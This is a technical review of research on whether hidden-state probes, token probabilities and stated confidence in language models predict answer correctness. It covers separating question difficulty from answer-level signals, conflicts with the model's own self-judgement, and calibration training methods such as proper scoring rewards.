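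*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case with the same numbers. An AI agent attempted two programming tasks from the Django web framework ten times each, and solved one task nine times and the other once.

Such a score can still help decide where to use more computation, but it is weaker evidence that a model knows the answer. *Inside-Out* (2025) argues that a probe can classify individual statements as right or wrong by detecting uncertainty, and that recognizing a wrong answer doesn't require knowing the right one. It therefore tests whether a probe ranks a question's correct candidate answers above its incorrect ones.

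### How far difficulty alone can go

To test how well difficulty predicts correctness in real data, Bulut scored each answer by the share of the model's other answers to the same problem that were correct. This score uses neither the text of the answer nor any hidden state. On 192,315 answers by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to 91,573 mathematics problems, its AUROC was 0.873, although for 92% of the problems the score came from a single other answer. On 64 difficult science questions that another model answered 256 times each, its AUROC was 0.917. Published probes on reasoning models have AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.95, so a high value in that range doesn't show that a probe detects anything specific to the particular answer.

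The score isn't quite constant within a question because it excludes the answer being rated. If a model answers twice and is right once, the correct answer gets 0 and the incorrect one gets 1. The within-question AUROC is 0 by construction, but with λ this small, the effect on the pooled value is negligible. Using the score on a new question would require grading other answers to it first, so the score only shows how much of an AUROC can come from question difficulty.

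Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found the same pattern in agents, which use tools and read the results over many turns. In 80,036 runs by three Llama models on programming tasks, the failure rate of a model's other runs on a task predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.945. When they gave all runs of a task the same score, the within-task AUROC was 0.5. In the data sets for which they report the share, more than 99.93% of the compared pairs were runs from different tasks or different models.

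### Token certainty

Zhou and colleagues tested scores based on token probabilities, not probes, using five reasoning models, two sets of competition math problems and one set of science questions. One of their four scores was the logit gap, the log probability of the most likely next token minus that of the twentieth most likely, averaged over the response. A large gap means the model strongly favors one continuation.

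On average, 99.05% of the pairs contained answers to different questions. The logit gap had an AUROC of 0.801 on these pairs and 0.583 on pairs that shared a question. Its pooled AUROC was 0.799, almost the same as for different questions. All four scores had higher AUROCs between questions than within them, for every model on every dataset. With each question weighted equally, the logit gap's within-question AUROC was 0.615, ranging from 0.529 for GPT-OSS-20B to 0.674 for Qwen3-8B.

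Part of this difference comes from which questions each comparison includes. Comparisons between questions include those a model always gets right and those it always gets wrong, which are the easiest to tell apart. When the researchers excluded these questions, the probability that the more accurately answered of two questions also had the higher average logit gap fell from 0.740 to 0.666.

The two kinds of information also appear at different points in a response. The first 1,000 tokens were enough to rank the questions about as well as longer stretches, but short openings were close to chance at separating correct from incorrect answers to the same question. Tokens near the end separated them better, and the tokens of the final answer alone gave an average within-question AUROC of 0.633.

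Zhou and colleagues applied this difference by using certainty in the first 1,000 tokens to decide how many answers to sample for each question, and certainty in the last 500 to weight the answers in a vote. Their method reached 79.5% accuracy, compared with 78.7% for an ordinary majority vote over 256 answers, and generated 82% fewer tokens. Most of the saving came from information about the question. The late scores added about one percentage point to accuracy and did not help every model.

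### Probes early in an answer

Bulut tested hidden states directly with a close reconstruction of a probe that Joey David published in 2025. The data were 128 mathematics problems, each with 256 answers from a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. The probe read hidden states from the first four tokens of the reasoning. Its pooled AUROC was 0.849, close to the 0.84 that David reported.

Bulut then applied the same probe to 5,632 answers to the 22 problems with enough right and wrong answers. The within-problem AUROC was 0.496, with a 95% interval from 0.466 to 0.527. This average weights each problem by its number of failures. Weighting by pairs, as in the identity, gives 0.515, which is also consistent with chance. The result was no better at nine later points, up to 512 tokens into the reasoning.

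The pooled AUROC also fell, to about 0.56 by the 32nd token. The probe apparently relied on information about the problem that remained in the hidden states just after the prompt and then faded.

A probe trained on many problems at once could also miss a weaker signal about individual answers. Recognizing hard problems lowers the training loss most, so the fitted direction will mainly reflect difficulty. After seeing the main results, Bulut checked for this by subtracting each problem's average hidden state from all its answers, which removes anything they have in common, and training a new probe on what remained. Tested on other problems, this probe was at chance after four tokens, reached 0.556 after 32, and stayed between 0.52 and 0.54 after that.

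Separate probes for each problem showed that the early signal came from only three of the 22 problems. After four tokens, AUROC on these three was between 0.78 and 0.92, but they accounted for only 84 of the 2,178 failures. In two of the three, failed answers were four to six times shorter than successful ones because the model had answered with little or no reasoning. Most failures in this test were therefore not visible in the first few tokens.

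Hidden-state probes on agents gave similar results. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues applied linear probes to two open models that had each attempted 500 programming tasks ten times. The probes used the hidden state at the end of the model's first, third, fifth or tenth turn. Average within-task AUROC was 0.509 for one model and 0.513 for the other. For the second model, the study would probably have detected a true value of 0.554 or more, so a weaker signal remains possible.

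For that second model, a baseline that used only the length of the run so far had a pooled AUROC 0.03 to 0.09 higher than the best probe's at every turn tested. The baseline's within-task AUROC was about 0.50, so length indicated which tasks were hard but not which attempts at a given task would fail.

The study's other predictors, which used the visible record of the run instead of hidden states, improved as runs went on. In the three Llama models' runs of at least ten turns, within-task AUROC rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. Failures were also easier to predict for weaker models. In a comparison of 17 models, within-task AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest and below 0.5 for the two strongest.

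Even 0.598 would be too low to justify stopping failing runs early and spending the saved computation elsewhere. In replays of recorded runs under fixed budgets, stopping runs early helped only once within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 with a large budget or 0.93 with a smaller one. Choosing tasks by their expected difficulty and compute use was much more effective.

### The looped-model exception

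*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* reports the strongest evidence that a probe can distinguish correct from incorrect answers to the same question early in the reasoning. It tested Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its 48 layers four times for every token. Each question gave some facts and rules and asked whether a statement was true, false or unknown. The probe read hidden states over the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and the test excluded answers that, according to a detector, had already stated a conclusion.

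The probe gave the correct answer the higher score in 74% of 73 same-question pairs, which came from 43 questions not used in training. The 95% interval for this within-question AUROC was 0.636 to 0.831. Token probabilities combined with features of the question ranked the correct answer higher in only 52% of pairs. Scoring every answer with a probe that had not trained on its question raised the number of pairs to 237, and the correct answer scored higher in 71% of them.

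A later check linked the signal to how soon the model gave its final answer. In 185 of the 237 pairs, the incorrect answer stated its conclusion earlier than the correct one. The probe was right in 76% of these pairs and 52% of the others, so it may have been detecting that the model was about to answer too early. Always choosing the answer with the later conclusion would have been right 78% of the time, but this rule couldn't be applied 48 tokens into the reasoning. Bulut's short failed answers are a similar case.

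The signal could also be detected without access to hidden states. A classifier that counted words in the same 48 tokens was right in 75% of the 73 pairs, and a fine-tuned text model did almost as well as the probe. The result hasn't been established beyond this model and task. The probe was right in 53% of pairs on grade-school arithmetic and 57% on the same logic questions with a related version of the model, and both intervals included chance.

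### Probes after the reasoning

Results from early in an answer may not hold at the end, when the hidden states can reflect the whole attempt, including any mistakes.

Xi and colleagues placed their probe between the reasoning and the final answer, and sampled ten responses to each question. The average within-question AUROC was 0.650 for Qwen3-14B and 0.637 for the other reasoning model, Ministral-3-8B. Both averages are above chance, but on every dataset the within-question AUROC was 0.07 to 0.24 below the pooled AUROC.

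The probe was also no better at distinguishing correct from incorrect answers to the same question than how often each answer appeared among the samples. Choosing the response with the highest probe score gave nearly the same accuracy as a majority vote, even with 32 sampled responses. The probe does have the advantage that it can score a single response, while measuring frequency requires several.

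Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, found stronger signals in finished programs, which they labeled by running tests. They averaged the hidden states over each program, subtracted the average for the problem, and used the difference between the means of passing and failing programs as the probe's direction. They studied DiffuCoder, a diffusion model that fills in masked tokens over several passes, and Qwen2.5-Coder, an ordinary language model that writes from left to right.

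For DiffuCoder, the probe's within-problem AUROC was 0.842, compared with 0.838 for a score based on the entropy of the model's token probabilities. For Qwen2.5-Coder, the probe's AUROC was 0.677, compared with 0.703 for the average log probability of the program's tokens. The DiffuCoder result comes from only 95 programs for 19 problems. The researchers also chose which layer to report by its score on the test programs, which favors the probes. The probes therefore detected correctness from the hidden states of finished programs, but they had no clear advantage over token probabilities.

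In another test, the researchers made small changes to programs, such as replacing "<" with "<=", and kept only the edited programs that still compiled. A DiffuCoder probe separated passing from failing versions with an AUROC of 0.670 on one benchmark and 0.692 on another. Broad differences in style can't explain this result, because the versions differed only by small edits.

Adjusting for measured difficulty is a weaker control, but it doesn't require both right and wrong answers to a question. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) tested probes on two Qwen3 models that had attempted hard mathematics problems. The probes had AUROCs of about 0.81 and ECEs of 0.014 and 0.024. After they removed the effects of five variables, including reasoning length and problem difficulty, AUROC fell to 0.73 and 0.72. Unmeasured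 differences between problems could account for some of the remaining discrimination, and a measured variable such as length may itself carry information about an individual attempt.

### The same test for verbal confidence

In *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) compared verbal confidence in correct and incorrect answers to the same question, but did not include a probe. They sampled 30 responses per question from nine models on mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning problems. After each response, they asked the model to rate its confidence, either as 0 or 1, or on a scale from 0 to 100. They also computed the average probability of the response's tokens and P(True), here the probability of the token "1" when the model is asked for a 0-or-1 rating.

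The researchers rescaled each score before computing ECE. To measure each score's practical value, they used it to weight a vote among ten responses. The last column of the table gives the number of responses needed to reach the same accuracy with an unweighted majority vote.

| Confidence score | ECE | Within-question discrimination | Responses needed without weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verbal, 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 0.522 | 11.1 |
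| Verbal, 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 0.561 | 14.4 |
| Token probability | 0.090 | 0.590 | 14.6 |
| P(True) | 0.030 | 0.623 | 18.6 |

The 0-or-1 rating had the lowest calibration error but was the worst at separating right from wrong answers to the same question. P(True) was the best at this and saved the most samples. Both scores come from the same kind of request, so the model's output probabilities, which are available without a probe, contained information that was lost when the model wrote a single digit.

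The paper's formula gives ties no credit, which would penalize verbal confidence more than P(True). But the published figures probably count ties as half. If a 0-or-1 rating scored 0.522 with no credit for ties, its AUROC would be roughly 0.7 or more under the usual half credit, which would be hard to reconcile with its small benefit in voting.

Verbal confidence on the 0-to-100 scale thus contained a little information about individual answers. Its score of 0.561 can't be compared directly with the 0.650 for Xi and colleagues' probe, because the models and questions were different and the probe was trained on labeled answers. Xi and colleagues also scored verbal confidence within questions in an appendix, but their main discussion of the test covers only the probe.

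The probe's lead over stated confidence in pooled AUROC doesn't show whether the probe is better at separating correct from incorrect answers to the same question. Each dataset had 1,000 questions, so at most about 0.1% of the pairs of correct and incorrect answers shared a question, and almost all of the lead came from comparing answers to different questions.

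## Cases where the truth and the model's own judgement disagree

A probe can have a good AUROC without detecting correctness itself, even when question difficulty plays no part. When a model has to judge whether its answer is right, its judgement usually matches the truth, so a probe trained on correct and incorrect answers may learn to predict that judgement instead. Suppose a model outputs "yes" for 80% of its correct answers and 20% of its incorrect ones. A probe that only reproduces these judgements has an AUROC of 0.80.

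### Four groups of answers

Lu tested for this by looking at answers the model misjudged. Four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered each question eight times. The questions were math problems and questions about which actor played a given film role. Lu kept the questions with at least one correct and one incorrect answer, and drew one of each at random. In a separate turn, Lu asked the model to say "Yes" or "No" to whether it believed the answer was correct. Lu kept a pair only if both verdicts were confident, with the probability of "Yes" at most 0.3 or at least 0.7.

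This gives four groups:

- correct answers that the model endorses
- correct answers that it rejects
- incorrect answers that it endorses
- incorrect answers that it rejects

Lu averaged the hidden states in each group at the last token of the answer, before the request for a verdict. If μ is a group's average, the two directions of interest are

correctness direction = ½ [μ(correct, yes) − μ(incorrect, yes) + μ(correct, no) − μ(incorrect, no)]

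self-judgement direction = ½ [μ(correct, yes) − μ(correct, no) + μ(incorrect, yes) − μ(incorrect, no)].

The first direction compares correct with incorrect answers that received the same verdict, and the second compares endorsed with rejected answers that are either all correct or all incorrect. Lu also computed a plain direction by subtracting the average activation for all incorrect answers from the average for all correct ones. This direction doesn't use the verdicts, so its labels are the same as those of an ordinary correctness probe.

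The test uses only correct answers that the model rejected and wrong answers that it endorsed. A score that tracks correctness should rank the rejected correct answers higher, and a score that tracks the model's own judgement should do the opposite.

### Results across models and subjects

Lu estimated each direction on one subject, tested it on conflicts from the other subject, and averaged the results over the middle and later layers. In the table, an AUROC below 0.5 for correctness means that endorsed errors usually scored higher than rejected correct answers.

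| Model | Fitted on, tested on | Plain direction, AUROC for correctness | Correctness direction, AUROC for correctness | Self-judgement direction, AUROC for verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Math, films | 0.278 | 0.300 | 0.750 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Films, math | 0.347 | 0.368 | 0.670 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Math, films | 0.206 | 0.222 | 0.823 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Films, math | 0.433 | 0.434 | 0.572 |
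| Qwen2.5 14B | Math, films | 0.279 | 0.286 | 0.708 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Films, math | 0.212 | 0.215 | 0.781 |
| OLMo 3 7B | Math, films | 0.126 | 0.167 | 0.928 |
| OLMo 3 7B | Films, math | 0.314 | 0.441 | 0.776 |

The plain direction followed the verdict in all eight tests, although Lu used no verdicts to compute it. The correctness direction, which holds the verdict fixed, gave similar results except in the last row.

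The correctness direction did little better on new questions from the subject it came from. Its AUROC was between 0.219 and 0.483 in seven of eight tests, and 0.693 in the other, Llama on math. At least one model therefore had a linear signal that distinguished correct from incorrect answers even when the model had confidently misjudged both, but only within one subject.

Question difficulty can't explain these results, because every question contributed one correct and one incorrect answer. Lu also re-estimated both directions from the differences between the two answers to each question, and the self-judgement direction still transferred better in all eight tests. The same was true after Lu removed the effects of answer length and average token probability from the scores.

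The directions also transferred to two multiple-choice datasets, where Lu inserted each option as if the model had chosen it. AUROCs were 0.544 to 0.823 for the self-judgement direction predicting the verdict and 0.206 to 0.487 for the correctness direction predicting correctness. To check that the verdicts reflected more than a tendency to say "Yes", Lu collected them again with the letters X and Y as the answers, swapping their meanings between prompts. The self-judgement direction still did better in all 16 comparisons, although four were inconclusive because the models had rejected very few correct answers.

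When the truth and a model's verdict conflicted on the film questions, token probability followed the truth, while the directions in the hidden states followed the verdict. Correct answers that a model rejected tended to have higher average token probability than errors it endorsed, with AUROCs of 0.55 to 0.69. On the math conflicts, the AUROCs were 0.23 to 0.49, which means the endorsed errors tended to have the higher probability.

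### What a reversed ranking means

A score can fail completely on conflicts and still be the best available predictor of correctness. Suppose a perfectly calibrated score is 0.9 for half of a model's answers and 0.1 for the other half. The model endorses every answer in the first half and rejects every answer in the second. The score's AUROC is 0.90 over all answers. But the conflicts are the incorrect answers scored 0.9 and the correct answers scored 0.1, so its AUROC on conflicts is 0.

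An AUROC below 0.5 on conflicts shows that the score and the verdict share information. The score could reflect either the verdict itself or the evidence that led to it, because an answer can be right even when all the evidence in the hidden state suggests it is wrong.

A more informative test is whether a score separates correct from incorrect answers that received the same verdict. Lu tested this with a regression on all four groups that compared answers to the same question. On the correctness direction, being correct raised an answer's score by about 0.2 to 0.45 standard deviations, and being endorsed raised it by about 0.7 to 1.4. The direction therefore contained some information about correctness beyond the yes-or-no verdict, though the verdict's effect was two to four times as large.

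Even the smaller effect may partly reflect self-judgement. A "Yes" with probability 0.99 and one with probability 0.71 count as the same verdict, and correct answers probably receive more of the high-probability ones. This difference would tilt the correctness direction toward the self-judgement direction, which would also explain why the correctness direction followed the verdict when the verdict and the truth disagreed.

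Lu's results also apply most directly to differences between averages, which can miss a signal that a fitted classifier would find. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers. The first is 3 for endorsed answers and −3 for rejected ones, and the second is 0.5 for correct answers and −0.5 for incorrect ones. If the model endorses 60% of its correct answers and 40% of its incorrect ones, the difference between the average states for correct and incorrect answers is (1.2, 1). Scored along this direction, endorsed errors get 3.1 and rejected correct answers get −3.1, so every endorsed answer ranks above every rejected one. Logistic regression could classify every answer correctly using only the second number.

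Lu's correctness direction would avoid this particular mistake, because comparing answers with the same verdict cancels the first number. The comparison would not cancel differences in how firm the verdicts were. A logistic probe might discount those differences too, so the probes in the direct comparisons may not fail on conflicts to the same degree. Lu did not test those probes or any models larger than 14 billion parameters.

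The sample was also unusual in that conflicts made up 25% to 45% of the answers, partly because Lu excluded questions that a model always got right or always got wrong. Qwen2.5 7B endorsed 93% of its correct math answers and 75% of its incorrect ones, so its verdict was a poor guide to correctness on these questions. The sample therefore doesn't show how often confident conflicts occur in ordinary use.

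### The angle between accuracy and stated confidence

Within a subject, Lu's correctness direction usually didn't give rejected correct answers the higher average score. It should have if correctness and self-judgement had perpendicular directions, so the two directions seem to overlap. Miao and Ungar's *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* seems to show the opposite. Its probes for accuracy and stated confidence were nearly perpendicular. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, stayed below 0.04 at every layer of Qwen2.5 7B.

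They went beyond this single pair and found ten directions that predicted accuracy and ten that predicted stated confidence. After they removed all ten confidence directions from the hidden states, an accuracy probe still explained 72% to 96% of the variance it had explained before. Most of the information about accuracy was therefore available without the information about stated confidence.

Probes with perpendicular weight vectors can still produce related scores. For example, if two numbers in the hidden state rise and fall together and each probe reads one of them, the probes' outputs will be strongly correlated. In Miao and Ungar's data, the strongest correlation between combinations of the accuracy and confidence directions was 0.40, and in most layers it was between 0.23 and 0.36.

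The angle also depends on the prompt and on how researchers compute the directions. When Miao and Ungar used differences between averages, as Lu did, the cosine similarity reached 0.26 with a prompt for only a confidence rating, but fell as low as −0.63 with a prompt for a rating followed by a solution. They attribute the reversal to interference from reasoning. But they took these hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so the instruction to solve the problem must have been enough to cause the reversal.

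The confidence direction controls the number a model states. Adding it to Qwen's hidden states raised average stated confidence on math problems from 66% to 92.5%, and subtracting it lowered the average to 29.3%. Miao and Ungar used the direction to make the stated number match the output of a recalibrated accuracy probe, which cut Qwen's ECE from 0.360 to 0.107. They compared the result with raw stated confidence, so much of the gain could have come from the labels used to fit the probe.

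The two studies also measured different things at different times. Miao and Ungar used hidden states from before the answer to predict how often the model solved a problem in 50 attempts, and the model rated its own ability without attempting the problem. Lu used hidden states from the end of a single answer, and the model judged that answer. A model can have a low chance of solving a problem and still give a confident "Yes" when it judges the answer it eventually gives.

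In experiments by Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, altering Gemma's hidden state just after an answer changed the confidence the model later stated in that answer, but altering it just before the answer had no effect. Probes explained about 20% of the variance in stated confidence before the answer and 75% after it. Much of the self-evaluation that Lu studied may therefore not exist yet at the point where Miao and Ungar measured their angle.

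### A stated number and a yes-or-no verdict

The studies also differ in how the model expressed its judgement, but stated confidence and a binary decision seem closely related. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had eight models answer questions and state their confidence. In a later prompt, each model decided whether to give its answer to a user or say "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted correctness, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average across 46 combinations of model, dataset and prompt.

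Some of this gap would arise even if stated confidence were purely an estimate of correctness. If a model passes whenever its estimate is below 0.5, the estimate predicts the decision perfectly but can't predict correctness perfectly. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could explain. In the four models that answered without reasoning, the remainder still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). Assuming that token probability captures most of the evidence about correctness, stated confidence apparently includes a component that is tied to the model's decision but barely related to correctness.

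Kumaran also trained probes on Gemma 4 31B's activations from just after its answer, before any mention of the decision it would have to make. These probes predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.94 and correctness with an AUROC of 0.66. At the end of the question, before the answer, the AUROCs were 0.68 and 0.53. So the information about the decision, like the confidence representation in the earlier Gemma experiments, emerges mostly once there is an answer to evaluate.

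The weight vectors of Kumaran's two post-answer probes were almost perpendicular (cosine similarity −0.01), so timing can't fully explain why Lu's directions overlap and Miao and Ungar's don't. Kumaran's probes, like Miao and Ungar's, used fitted weights, which can be perpendicular even when differences between averages are not. The findings are compatible, but nobody has compared the directions for correctness, stated confidence and a yes-or-no verdict in the same model, at the same position and with the same method.

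### After the user pushes back

A probe's score can also diverge from the truth during a conversation. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) fitted linear probes to models' first answers to trivia questions, then kept the probe weights fixed while a user sent a second message. The user asked the model to answer again, agreed with it, or challenged it and proposed a different answer.

When Qwen2.5 7B repeated a wrong answer after being asked to answer again, the probe's score rose by an average of 0.32 on questions outside its training data. If the probe tracked the truth, its score should have stayed low, since the answer was still wrong. The score also rose when the model switched to a correct answer that the user had supplied. Tran concludes that the score tracks the answer the model keeps.

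The rise on repeated errors is weak evidence on its own, because the score may rise for any repeated answer. That would make the score's probabilities too high without changing how it ranks answers. The rise was also less general than it first appeared. On held-out questions, it persisted for only two of the six models Tran checked, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B.

The ranking changed when the user challenged Qwen2.5 7B and proposed a wrong answer. Accuracy fell from 59% to 44%. The table compares four signals on the same 195 questions before and after the challenge.

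| Signal | AUROC before | AUROC after | ECE before | ECE after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stated confidence | 0.564 | 0.729 | 0.497 | 0.375 |
| Token probability | 0.852 | 0.630 | 0.230 | 0.411 |
| Probe | 0.848 | 0.649 | 0.118 | 0.260 |
| P(True) | 0.852 | 0.862 | 0.220 | 0.203 |

Before the challenge, the probe was far better than stated confidence on both metrics. Afterward it still had the lower ECE, but stated confidence had the higher AUROC. With only 195 answers, the 0.08 difference in AUROC could be due to chance. In Tran's pre-registered pilot test, the probe predicted correctness after a challenge slightly better than stated confidence did, but the interval for the difference included zero. The probe's AUROC fell from 0.848 to 0.649, much more than sampling error would explain.

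Qwen's average stated confidence fell from 28% to 10% after the challenge, while its accuracy fell from 59% to 44%. Stated confidence therefore remained about 30 points too low on average, despite its lower ECE after the challenge.

P(True) also reflects self-judgement, but its AUROC hardly changed. If the probe had measured the same judgement, its AUROC should have stayed stable too. This makes it harder to extend Lu's finding to conversations. "The model's own judgement" can thus refer to several signals that agree on a first answer but diverge after a challenge. Ordinary distribution shift may also have lowered the probe's AUROC, because its training data contained no answers given under pressure.

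### What the probe can add to the model's judgement

A probe that partly reads the model's judgement of its own answer can still outperform stated confidence. Suppose a model states 95% confidence in two answers but, when asked whether each is correct, would say "Yes" with probability 0.99 for the first and 0.72 for the second. A probe that detects this difference can rank the answers, while the stated confidence can't. In this case, "the model knows more than it says" means that the stated number omits detail from the model's evaluation of the answer, not that the model represents the truth while claiming something else.

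Tran's first-turn results fit this weaker reading. The probe's AUROC was 0.28 higher than that of stated confidence, but P(True), the model's graded verdict on its own answer, did just as well as the probe without a classifier or labeled answers. The probe and P(True) might still contain different information.

Sparse autoencoders provide another kind of evidence. They break hidden states down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?* (2026) used them to separate features linked to uncertainty, to incorrect answers, and to both. Three of the 102 features linked to both were enough to predict correctness usefully. Accuracy rose from 62% to 81% when the model answered only the 53% of questions selected using these three features. A good predictor of correctness can therefore rely on features that are also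 linked to uncertainty.

The distinction matters most for confident errors. If a model gives a wrong medical answer and states 95% confidence, the user needs a signal that is low even though the model would endorse the answer. A probe that mainly tracks the model's own judgement will tend to miss these errors, even if it has a high AUROC over all answers. Lu's regression suggests that hidden states contain some information that could help detect them, but it doesn't show how many endorsed errors a probe would catch at a useful threshold.

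Conflict cases also don't show how much of a probe's ordinary AUROC comes from self-judgement, because they leave out the answers on which the model's verdict and the truth agree. Those answers are usually the majority. Lu's sample also leaves out hesitant verdicts. A direct comparison could measure how much adding the probe's score to stated confidence and P(True) improves predictions of correctness on new answers. Reporting the gain separately for answers the model judges correct would show whether the probe helps identify the errors among them.

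## Comparisons after the model is trained to state its confidence

Training a model on labeled answers removes the advantage that labels give a probe over ordinary verbal confidence. If the model's trained verbal confidence then ranks answers as well as the probe does, the original gap probably came from how the model reported its confidence, because it had the information or could easily compute it. If the probe still ranks answers better, the stated confidence still leaves out some information in the hidden states.

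In most of the studies so far, training closes much of the AUROC gap between probes and verbal confidence. But fine-tuning can change what a model computes as well as what it reports, so the smaller gap doesn't show that the model only learned to report what it already computed. Fine-tuning may have changed both in Liu and colleagues' fine-tuned control.

### Fine-tuning on success rates

The simplest method resembles the one Lin and colleagues used in 2022. Researchers sample several answers to each training question, compute the share that are correct, and write that share after one of the answers as its confidence. They then fine-tune the model on this text. A variant uses the share of samples that agree with the answer, which requires no answer key.

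Many studies fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and adds a learned correction BA, where B has only r columns and A has r rows. With r = 16, the correction to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 131,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16.8 million.

In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli used LoRA to train Gemma 3 4B on 2,000 trivia questions, each with ten sampled answers. The target confidence was 95% if all ten answers were correct and 5% if none were, with steps in between. The targets were therefore based on how many answers were correct, although the "self-consistency" in the title refers to agreement among answers.

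The pre-registered plan kept only questions whose most common answer was correct, so that the model wouldn't learn wrong answers. This removed 893 questions, most of which had a target of 5%. Nearly all the remaining targets were close to 95%, so the model could minimize its loss by always stating 95%. On 1,000 new questions, AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509, which meant stopping under the plan's decision rule.

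Cacioli then departed from the plan and trained on all 2,000 questions. AUROC rose by 0.220 to 0.774, compared with 0.805 for the main probe and 0.837 for the best of six probes on the original model. However, Cacioli reports the gain as 0.168, with a 95% interval from 0.132 to 0.203. The AUROC of 0.774 can be reproduced from the model's stated confidence, with half credit for ties. The model stated 95% for 498 answers, of which 77.1% were correct, and 5% for 494 answers, of which 22.3% were correct.

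They also imply an ECE of about 0.18, which the paper doesn't report. The original model stated at least 95% confidence in nearly every answer but got 57% right, so its ECE was above 0.35. Training therefore improved both metrics but left the model overconfident when it stated 95% and underconfident when it stated 5%.

The training loss helps explain why the model used only two values. It rewards only the exact target text, not numbers close to the target. If a question looks 77% likely to have a target of 95% and 23% likely to have a target of 5%, the model minimizes the loss by giving those two numbers probabilities of 0.77 and 0.23. When it then writes the more probable number, it states 95%, whereas the average weighted by probability would be 74%.

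As a control, Cacioli trained a second model on the same answers with the confidence targets shuffled among the questions. Its AUROC was 0.501, so practice with the format can't explain the improvement. But shuffling also breaks the link between a question's topic and its target, so the control can't show whether the first model learned to report its own uncertainty or learned which kinds of trivia questions Gemma gets wrong.

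The improvement carried over only weakly to multiple-choice exam questions, where AUROC rose from 0.535 to 0.616. Training also lowered accuracy on the trivia questions by 7.5 percentage points, so the AUROCs before and after training were computed on different sets of answers.

### Rewards for accurate probabilities

A loss based on squared error does give credit for being close. *ConfTuner* (2025) applies one to the probabilities of the confidence values a model could state. If the model gives the value c_k a probability q_k, the loss for one answer is

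Σ q_k (c_k − y)²,

where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. For similar questions with a 77% success rate, this loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the value nearest 77%. The method needs only correctness labels, because the loss itself leads the model to the right probability.

Reinforcement learning can use the same idea. The model generates answers with stated confidence, a program computes a reward for each, and training makes the high-reward responses more probable. Rewarding only correctness gives the model no reason to state an accurate probability. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* describes a method called RLCR, by Damani and colleagues, that adds a Brier-type penalty. For an answer with stated confidence c, the reward is

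R = y − (c − y)².

If the answer has probability p of being correct, the expected reward is

p − [(c − p)² + p(1 − p)] = p² − (c − p)².

For any given answer, the model gets the highest expected reward by stating a confidence c equal to p, the probability that the answer is correct. An answer with a 70% chance of being correct gives an expected reward of 0.49 at a stated confidence of 70%, and 0.43 at 95%. When c = p, the expected reward is p², which increases with p, so the model also does best to choose the answer most likely to be correct. The penalty alone wouldn't guarantee this, because a model could avoid it by giving an absurd answer and stating 0% confidence.

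A reward that looks reasonable can encourage a model to exaggerate its confidence. Suppose a model that states confidence c earns c if its answer is correct and loses c if it is incorrect. If the answer has probability p of being correct, the expected reward is c(2p − 1), so the model maximizes it by stating 100% whenever p is above one half. A proper scoring rule avoids this because stating p maximizes the expected reward.

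*Rewarding Doubt* uses another proper rule, which gives a reward of log c for a correct answer and log(1 − c) for an incorrect one. The expected reward is also highest at c = p, but this rule penalizes extreme errors much more heavily. A wrong answer at 99% confidence receives a penalty of 4.6, compared with 0.98 under the squared penalty.

Even with a proper reward, reinforcement learning gives feedback only on the confidence values a model states during training. If a model almost always states 95%, it rarely states 40%, so it rarely gets the higher reward that 40% would bring on a hard question. This is one reason training can improve ECE without improving AUROC, as it did in the Qwen3-8B experiment of Wang and colleagues. They addressed this by adding supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning, with targets spread across the whole confidence scale. The fine-tuning trained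 the model to state low confidence in wrong answers without training it to reproduce those answers. With this step, all five reinforcement learning methods they tested did better on both calibration and discrimination.

### What a probe adds after calibration training

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* used a mathematics experiment to test whether a probe was still useful after a model is trained to state its confidence. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with DCPO, which updates the reasoning and the stated confidence separately because rewards for accuracy and calibration can push the same weights in conflicting directions. They fitted a probe to hidden states from just before the final answer.

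On competition problems, the probe had a higher AUROC than token probability (0.929 vs. 0.865) but a higher (worse) ECE than recalibrated verbal confidence (0.143 vs. 0.125). Token probability had the second-highest AUROC, so the AUROC of the trained verbal confidence was at most 0.865.

Those two ECEs differ by 0.018, but the paper reports a difference of 0.040, with a 95% interval from 0.009 to 0.074. (The reported AUROC difference of 0.064, with an interval from 0.023 to 0.109, does match.) The reported ECE interval excludes zero, but an interval of the same width around 0.018 would run from about −0.01 to 0.05, so verbal confidence may have no real advantage in ECE. The evidence for the probe's lead in ranking is much stronger. After calibration training, the hidden states still contained information that neither token probability nor stated confidence fully captured.

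### Teaching a model to state its probe's scores

A third approach trains the model to say what a probe would have said. Xi and colleagues did this with Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B in five steps:

1. They sampled 20 responses to each of 15,000 trivia questions.
2. They scored every response with a probe on the hidden state between the reasoning and the answer.
3. They replaced the confidence numbers in the response, including any in the reasoning, with the probe's score.
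4. They used another language model to find, for each question, one response whose wording still fitted the new number.
5. They fine-tuned the base version of the model, from before its training as a reasoning model, on 10,000 of these responses.

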